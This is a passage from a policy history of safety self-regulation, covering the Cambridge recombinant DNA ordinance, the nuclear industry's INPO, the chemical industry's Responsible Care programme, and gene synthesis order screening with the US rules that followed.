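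This is a good defence of how Asilomar handled accidents. The narrow agenda probably helped, since a conference that also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings might have agreed on nothing. It is a poor defence against the complaint about misuse, because a weakened strain offers no protection against someone who deliberately chooses a strong one. (Screening of DNA orders is a much later attempt to deal with that problem.)

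Voluntary restraint also lasts only as long as the participants believe in it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation.

### Harvard's laboratory

On 19 February 1976 Harvard placed a short classified advertisement in a local newspaper, announcing a public meeting on plans to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the most detailed history of the episode, reports that the advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA and that few people came. Harvard intended to build a P3 laboratory, at a cost of $600,000 according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Guideline Dilemma* (1978). The city manager saw no reason to intervene, because nobody had raised a health issue.

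Some Harvard biologists then raised concerns. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if Harvard built the laboratory. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the plan. As with the Detroit reactor, elected officials learned of the experts' doubts from an insider. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

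Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, so he was not a neutral judge. But his political base was East Cambridge, an industrial district whose residents had long complained that others decided where to put hazardous workplaces without considering their health. When the *Phoenix* asked about the danger to Cambridge, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee answered, "Why talk just about Cambridge?" He said people came to Harvard from all over, so an escaped organism might concern the whole world. He meant to play down the local risk, but his answer also supports giving people outside Harvard a say.

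The council held hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. He asked whether an isolated P4 laboratory would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this happened in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

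At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year, says the moratorium covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, although later accounts often describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council could act because Massachusetts gave towns broad powers over anything that might injure public health. It extended the moratorium twice, to a total of seven months. Harvard lost little from the last extension because its laboratory was not yet ready, but MIT already had P3 laboratories ready to use.

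### The citizens' board

The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter how he had chosen the members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the issue had reached the city through scientists' disagreement about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

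Sullivan therefore appointed nine residents, none of them research scientists. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, and an infectious-disease doctor. By January the press was reporting eight members. The members were not a random sample of the city, as the citizens' assemblies some people now propose for AI would be. They were also not all neutral, since one of them, Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People.

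Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval and request reports and laboratory plans from the universities. He also asked Harvard and MIT to send the health commissioner the minutes of their biohazards committees and to invite him to every meeting. The board relied on the universities to comply voluntarily, but the moratorium gave them a strong reason to do so.

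The members met twice a week for about four months and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In their report, which reached the council in January 1977, they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions.

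Probably the most important addition was a rule that every P3 experiment use bacteria of at least the "EK2" standard, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board by then, said the rule came from a University of Michigan study. He expected the NIH to move some experiments from P4 laboratories down to P3, and wanted "one more caution" that would burden researchers little. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson, who supported the research, had only one reservation, which was that he thought the rules strict enough for P4 experiments. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement".

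Praise from both sides is reasonable evidence that laypeople can handle a technical dispute if they have enough time and can question the experts. The members only had to recognise a good safety measure, not invent one. They also had an advantage over a scientific panel, as they explained in their report. They had no professional sympathy for the researchers, so lost grants and departing staff never became an issue in their deliberations.

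However, Harvard and MIT campaigned hard for public support during the moratorium, and according to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument. The board also accepted much of Asilomar's framing. Giving citizens a say did not widen the question, because the city had asked them only about public health. The board called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says that people completely ignored deliberate misuse.

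### A law that covered everyone

The Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* 9–0 on 7 February 1977. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines and the board's additions compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, and banned any that needed more containment than P3 with EK2 bacteria. University biohazards committees had to include a technician and an outside community member approved by a city health board. Institutions had to investigate unusual illnesses among laboratory workers and report them to the city.

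A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. If the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it took effect in Cambridge. Breaking the rules carried a fine of $200 a day. The health commissioner's power to close a laboratory was a much stronger threat, because a full year of fines would have come to $73,000, about an eighth of the price of Harvard's laboratory.

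David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, complained to his provost that the city forbade research the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, accepted that many biologists felt at a disadvantage, but replied that if they lacked safe enough organisms, they had a reason to create some.

The ordinance also closed a gap in the federal system. The NIH enforced its guidelines through its funding, so a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them. The city's rules applied to companies too, and their authority came from an elected council rather than a funder.

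### How companies responded

Some companies in California tried to avoid local rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

In 1980, Biogen became the first biotechnology company to choose a site in Cambridge. By then the city's Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could barely function, and Biogen's inquiry revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules a year after passing them. Few people had noticed, probably because Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines.

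Biogen chose to help Cambridge write new rules. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and a vice president wrote that "the battle" had "been fought" there, while neighbouring towns remained uncertain. Scheffler argues that a company about to spend millions of dollars on a building cared more about predictable rules than lenient ones.

The negotiations dealt with the scale of production, a problem that academic research had rarely raised. University experiments generally used less than 10 litres of culture, and even a pilot factory would need at least ten times as much. Some sewers near Biogen's site were wooden pipes more than a century old that leaked into basements, so the company promised to sterilise its waste before discharging it. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to annual permit reviews. The council replaced the reviews with an annual inspection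 and passed the revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned the value of settled rules when it planned to open a site in Somerville, which had none. It gave up the site after 200 residents turned out to question its plans. It then opened a laboratory in Boston, where it again met organised opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. These two cases do not prove that strict rules attract industry in general, since both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard.

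The rules did not prevent every release. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen told the public the organism was not dangerous, but its president sampled water from the sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials. Without local oversight, the company might not have had to explain the release to the city.

Biotechnology also changed the city's interests by bringing jobs and taxes to a place that had lost much of its industry. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci telling him privately that he would "roast" him at a public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge. In the 1990s the industry's trade association promoted a model ordinance, based on Cambridge's, that left approval to local health boards rather than public hearings. Companies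 had thus come to support public rules, but ones that gave the public fewer chances to object. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. The 1993 text in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires all users in the city to follow the NIH guidelines.

### Back to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The participants produced 27 statements they called "entreaties", which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. Their subjects included synthetic cells, the use of AI in biotechnology,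 and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers. That is about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty does not necessarily represent the view of the whole meeting. The entreaties are also not binding. Asilomar's 1975 recommendations gained force because the NIH attached similar rules to its grants, and a funder or legislature would have to do something comparable for the entreaties to gain force.

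GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that civil society groups, scientists and academics revived the old objection before the meeting, challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce. At least one participant also recognized how limited the group was. Kong's *On Trust* (2025), one of the entreaties, calls the gathering "our own collective bubble".

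## Safety clubs run by nuclear utilities and chemical makers

The biotechnology companies that came to Cambridge worked under rules passed by an elected council. Nuclear utilities and chemical makers instead tried self-regulation, each after a disaster at one company had damaged the reputation of all the others. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical makers responded with the Responsible Care programme. INPO has a strong reputation, while Responsible Care had a poor early record on pollution.

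### How the nuclear club works

The main study of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees describes an extraordinary change in how American nuclear plants operated after Three Mile Island, and considers self-regulation a surprising success. The utilities were hostages of each other because another meltdown at any plant might have turned the country against all of them.

INPO can put pressure on a badly run plant in several ways, roughly in this order.

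1. Inspectors visit the plant, and executives from other utilities may go with them. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, describes the inspectors as experienced plant operators who know where to look for trouble.
2. INPO gives the plant an overall rating, which it keeps confidential. In the 1980s the worst category was 5.
3. The inspectors present their findings to the chief executive in person. A plant that does badly gets its next inspection early, with shorter visits in between to check on progress.
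4. If the chief executive does not act, INPO can bring in advisers from the rest of the industry and take its complaint to the company's board. He then has to answer to his peers, whose own plants would suffer from an accident at his.
5. A company that left INPO might lose its insurance. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. He adds that the Price–Anderson Act had by then made the utilities, in effect, insurers of one another.
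6. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, can order the plant to close. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The claim about insurance comes from a single blogger, but it fits Shavell's point that insurers need to observe precautions, and INPO's inspectors are well placed to observe them.

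The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of the effectiveness of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to its work with workers, managers and senior executives. It also cites the influence of the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral. INPO encouraged plants to look for and correct their own faults.

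### Peach Bottom

The process is unusually well documented for Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that belonged to the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president then forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, the managers were so defensive that INPO sent a special letter about it. Pate also met privately with the top two executives in April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods. That October the plant moved up one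 category.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also pressing the company, but it too had little effect. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive privately. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months.

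Pressure from INPO had therefore had 27 months to work and had failed, even though its inspectors had correctly identified the problem.

After the shutdown the company asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers, but it sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan blamed the operators. INPO, the panel and the NRC all thought the trouble started at head office. In August Pate told the board's committee that the company had not changed its basic approach to running nuclear plants, and that any improvements were unlikely to last. INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned it to the lowest category. When the inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

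INPO also could not force the company to share evidence. In December the company refused to let INPO read the interviews from the internal investigation, and relented only after Pate argued at length with the chief operating officer by phone. The interviews filled seven inches of paper, and nobody had summarized them. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators fought with rubber bands and paper balls.

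Pate then wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, records that Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms were published. By late April the company had a new chief executive, who told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) that the shutdown order had been necessary. The company had also hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear operations, 12 of them as managers or supervisors.

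Peer pressure from INPO seems to have influenced what changed, because INPO insisted that the board look at head office as well as the control room. But the board had other reasons to listen. Three Mile Island Alert puts the company's loss from the shutdown at $58 million by January 1988. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) had directed the company to lower the energy costs it was recovering from customers, after objections to its charging them for replacement power. NRC chairman Zech promised that the plant would not restart until the NRC was satisfied that it was safe. Austin resigned five days after he sent the letter to the NRC, so publicity may have mattered as much as anything INPO said in private.

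### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002 maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Plants like this one add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the reactor. Water had leaked through cracks and evaporated, and the acid it left behind had eaten away the steel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was six inches deep and reached the vessel's stainless steel liner. It did not cause an accident, but GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue the industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

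Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors found evidence of corrosion dating back to at least 1998. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists filters clogged with boric acid and corroded metal, deposits on the air coolers, and large amounts of acid on the reactor lid. INPO had probably inspected the plant at least once between 1998 and 2002.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the owner, the rest of the industry and the NRC itself for failing to learn from other plants, where two similar cases had occurred in 1987. This criticism also applies to INPO, because it expected plants to study each other's mishaps. In 1986 Pate had complained to Peach Bottom's owners that they had not trained their operators on similar events elsewhere.

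INPO was better at explaining the failure at Davis-Besse afterwards. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) describes a confidential report in which INPO told utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety and that other plants might have the same problem.

The NRC, the public regulator, failed at the same time. It had allowed the plant to delay a shutdown for inspection. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by Schaefer, said the NRC admitted giving Davis-Besse little attention because other plants were taking up its time. Two layers of inspection are safer than one if their mistakes are independent. Here both missed the same problem, possibly because both relied on the plant's own account of its condition. The NRC later fined the owner more than $5 million, according to its *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

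### The chemical industry's codes

Chemical makers also had a reputation to repair. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied codes of this kind, observes that trade associations have regulated their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

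The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme by 2000. The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products.

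The codes required firms to adopt certain practices but not to achieve specific results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the firm had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox wrote their paper.

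Antitrust law was part of the reason the association did not discipline its members more, since punishing a company may help its rivals. Pitofsky, in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, recognised that danger but thought the law should not block well-intended programmes, so the law probably allowed the association to discipline members more than it did.

Defenders of the programme argued that it could work without penalties. Companies that lagged behind might feel embarrassed in front of the others at the thousands of meetings the association held each year. Managers might gradually adopt the values in the codes, and firms might copy methods that cut both pollution and costs. These are reasonable hopes, and INPO relied on some of the same mechanisms.

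### Why poor performers join

The main theoretical worry about a club like this is adverse selection, in which the wrong firms tend to join when the club cannot tell good members from bad. Membership offers some protection because, after a spill, a firm can tell a court or a newspaper that it followed the industry's accepted practice, and this is most useful to the firms most likely to have a spill.

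Suppose membership costs $1 million a year in fees and paperwork, and the badge is worth $2 million a year to a clean firm and $10 million to a dirty one. Meeting the codes would cost the clean firm another $500,000 and the dirty firm another $20 million.

- With no checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the codes and gains $10 million − $1 million = $9 million. The clean firm joins, follows the codes and gains $500,000.
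- With inspections and expulsion, the dirty firm would have to spend $21 million for a badge worth $10 million, so it stays out. The clean firm still gains $500,000.

If outsiders notice that members are no cleaner than other firms, the badge loses value. Once it is worth less than $1.5 million to the clean firm, that firm leaves, and the club's reputation worsens further. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which firms that joined in good faith become less careful because the badge protects them.

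King and Lenox found some support for adverse selection. Firms were more likely to be members in 1990 if they polluted more than was normal for their size and line of business (a correlation of 0.08) or if they worked in dirtier parts of the industry (0.27). Members therefore tended to be in dirtier lines of business but were only slightly dirtier than their direct competitors.

It is hard to say that the founding members chose Responsible Care, because they already belonged to the association, which existed largely to lobby, and the programme came with their membership. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence of which firms choose to join. They too polluted more than firms that stayed out, but so did the firms that left. King and Lenox did not find that large numbers of dirty firms joined or that large numbers of clean ones left.

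### Pollution and accidents among members

King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

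Members' scores improved 0.045 standard deviations a year more slowly than other firms'. This difference was statistically significant but disappeared when King and Lenox used a method that controls for fixed differences between firms. That method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were not getting dirtier in absolute terms. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped more outside the club than inside it, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

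Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that these comparisons did not properly account for selection. If firms that find it hard to cut pollution are the ones that join, the programme will look less effective than it is. They therefore looked for something that would push a firm to join without affecting the plant being studied. In their example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, and membership would then cover its Louisiana plant, which the pressure would not otherwise have affected. The method fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, although statistical tests can partly check for this.

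An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee attributable to membership. Several of its estimates showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The final 2013 version covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years. It estimated the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%, about four times the average yearly reduction of 4% among all the plants.

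These results depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data of the early version, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants differed from the others in size, location and exposure to new clean-air rules, among other things, and the advantage disappeared once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for these differences. The evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution is fairly strong, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker because the size of the effect changed considerably between versions.

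By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, in a study of 2,963 plants over the same years. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the club, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100, or about 15% if both methods started from the same accident rate. The paper also reports a reduction of 5.75 per 100 in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes. This exceeds the fall in all accidents, which is hard to explain unless the samples differed, so the larger estimates deserve some caution. Even the smallest estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

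The same club may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Firms therefore have good reason to follow advice about preventing explosions even if nobody checks. An explosion also draws more attention to the whole industry than a slow leak does.

### What certification added

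The association eventually accepted that self-assessment was not enough. In 2002 a representative of the programme told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 members had to be certified by an outside auditor.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with non-members' plants before and after third-party certification was introduced. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

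Certification may have helped despite the null result, particularly with accidents, which are too rare for small effects to show up easily. Auditors may also have had less to improve if membership had already prevented many accidents. But the results are disappointing for anyone who thinks that outside checks are what these programs lack. An auditor can confirm that a firm has a management system without confirming that it pollutes less, and may have no power over a firm that fails to reduce its pollution.

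King was more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also wrote that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation, an outside threat from government or campaigners, and a forum for revising the rules. By that standard, certification gave Responsible Care only part of what it lacked.

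### Which differences mattered

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Practically every American nuclear utility | 130 of about 1,500 firms in 1990, owning about a third of the plants |
| Checks | Visits by INPO's inspectors | Firms' own annual assessments |
| Last resort | The NRC could close the plant | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| Competition between members | Limited by government regulation | Ordinary commercial competition |
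| Main harm in question | Accidents | Pollution and accidents |

Companies in each industry shared a reputation, so that cannot explain the difference. Inspection alone cannot explain it either, given what happened at Peach Bottom before the shutdown and in the chemical industry after 2005.

The NRC's power to close a plant is a better explanation. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the events at Peach Bottom fit this well. Near-compulsory membership probably helped too, since adverse selection cannot occur if everyone has to join. The lack of competition probably also helped, because a utility could teach another how to run its reactor without losing customers, whereas chemical makers had more to lose by sharing what they knew.

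The type of harm may matter as much as any of these factors. People praise INPO for preventing accidents but criticize Responsible Care over pollution. If the accident study is right, Responsible Care also helped prevent some accidents.

Comparing two industries cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the industries differ in all of these ways at once. It also cannot show how much INPO achieved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all firms in concentrated industries tend to join such programmes at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Other things also changed after Three Mile Island, including regulation and operators' experience, so the favourable view of INPO relies on histories like Rees's rather than on measured effects. These cases also do not show how a club would perform without a regulator that could physically stop the dangerous activity,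 as the NRC could at a power station.

### The price of confidentiality

INPO has a good argument for keeping its ratings secret. Managers would show inspectors less if they expected the inspectors' notes to appear in a newspaper, and inspectors might soften their language to avoid a scandal. Pate's letters were extremely blunt, and he probably would not have written them that way for publication. But secrecy also serves the utilities. According to Schaefer, INPO's confidential reports are meant partly to prevent tighter federal regulation.

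This arrangement worked against people who lived near Peach Bottom. For almost fifteen months before the shutdown, INPO and the company's executives knew that inspectors had put the plant in the worst category. Residents did not, so they could not ask the NRC to act on the rating or consider it when deciding whether to move. The governor of Pennsylvania did not formally petition for public hearings on the company's management until January 1988, ten months after the shutdown. In the Davis-Besse case, the public learned of INPO's warning about other plants only because somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times*. INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details.

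Confidentiality also protects INPO from scrutiny. Outsiders cannot judge its performance at Davis-Besse without knowing whether it warned the owner before 2002 or gave the plant good marks, and INPO does not publish its ratings. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this secrecy counts against INPO's legitimacy, however good its results may be. Responsible Care was easier to judge because the law required plants to publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The two clubs' reputations may therefore differ partly because outsiders could measure only Responsible Care's failures.

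One compromise would be to publish each rating after a delay, giving managers time to correct faults before the public heard of them. With a one-year delay, Peach Bottom's worst rating would have become public in January 1987, more than two months before the NRC closed the plant.

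## Gene synthesis and the company consortium that screens orders

Companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. Unlike the safety clubs of nuclear utilities and chemical makers, it was not formed after a disaster. Members agree to check what customers order and who those customers are. For most of the consortium's history, no regulator could compel a company to do this, so the IGSC is a useful test of how a safety club performs without government enforcement.

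### What the companies sell

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company online, and the company will build the DNA from chemicals and post it to them. Nearly all of these orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences belong to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genetics research centre, describes the worry that a terrorist might no longer need a physical sample of a virus. The containment rules that followed Asilomar do not address that danger.

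The danger drew wide attention in 2006, when a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA, far short of a complete virus, and had it delivered to a London flat. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an American association of engineering biologists, credits the episode with turning attention to screening.

Companies screen orders in two steps. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies need both checks because a laboratory that develops vaccines may have a good reason to order a sequence that almost nobody else should have.

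### The consortium's rules

Five companies announced the consortium in November 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They published a Harmonized Screening Protocol, whose five parts Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* sets out. Members agree to:

1. screen the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order against a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium developed;
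2. establish who the customer is;
3. keep records for at least eight years;
4. refuse suspicious orders, and report them to the authorities where appropriate;
5. obey the laws on handling and exporting dangerous biological material.

The consortium updated the protocol in 2017 and had 23 members by 2022. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that nobody has to test it again. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. On this point the consortium is closer to the early Responsible Care programme than to INPO, whose inspectors returned repeatedly.

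The consortium's founders claimed to hold 80% of the market for synthetic DNA, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009). *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the American think tank IFP, later gave roughly the same share for the enlarged consortium. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the think tank AEI, says only that members have most of the world's capacity. The 80% figure therefore deserves some caution, particularly because the founders had an interest in reporting a high number.

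Even if the estimate of the consortium's market share is right, it probably overstates the protection that screening provides. Suppose that 100 companies sell synthetic DNA and that the 25 in the consortium make 80% of it. A malicious customer needs only one careless supplier and can choose among the other 75. Some companies outside the consortium do screen their orders, so membership is an imperfect guide to which companies are careful. The number of companies that do not screen at all matters most.

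Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on biological security, wants more than 80% of *companies* to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of providers to recognise worrying sequences in realistic tests.

### Why a careless rival can win the order

Screening costs a company money, but most of the benefit goes to others. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the radio station KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays more or less fixed, because an order that comes close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time.

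If one order in 50 needs an hour of an employee's time, at $100 an hour, screening costs an average of $2 per order.

- If a typical order sells for $400, screening takes 0.5% of the price.
- If the price falls to $20, screening takes 10%.

A provider that skips screening could charge 10% less, deliver sooner and accept customers whom a careful company would turn away, and Gammack says these advantages may win it the order. The danger here comes from careless firms that stay outside the consortium and attract the customers its members refuse, whereas adverse selection threatened Responsible Care from within.

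Gronvall proposed requiring every researcher with federal funding to buy from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then bring those companies customers as well as costs. The government adopted a version of this idea about five years later.

### American rules since 2010

| Date | Step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Nobody, since it was advice |
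| 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Nobody, though a presidential order that year called for a link to federal funding |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Recipients of federal funding for the life sciences, and their suppliers |
| May 2025 | Presidential order to revise or replace the framework | Federal agencies |
| November 2026 | National policy that replaced the framework | Recipients of federal funding for the life sciences, with full force from October 2027 |

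HHS published its first draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), about a week after the consortium's announcement. The draft received 22 written responses, according to the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The 2023 revision also addressed customers, as well as makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

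The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money. Suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. His order also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group ARI welcomed this request in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), on the grounds that only Congress could clearly extend the rules to work without federal funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of the policy after the order as uncertain.

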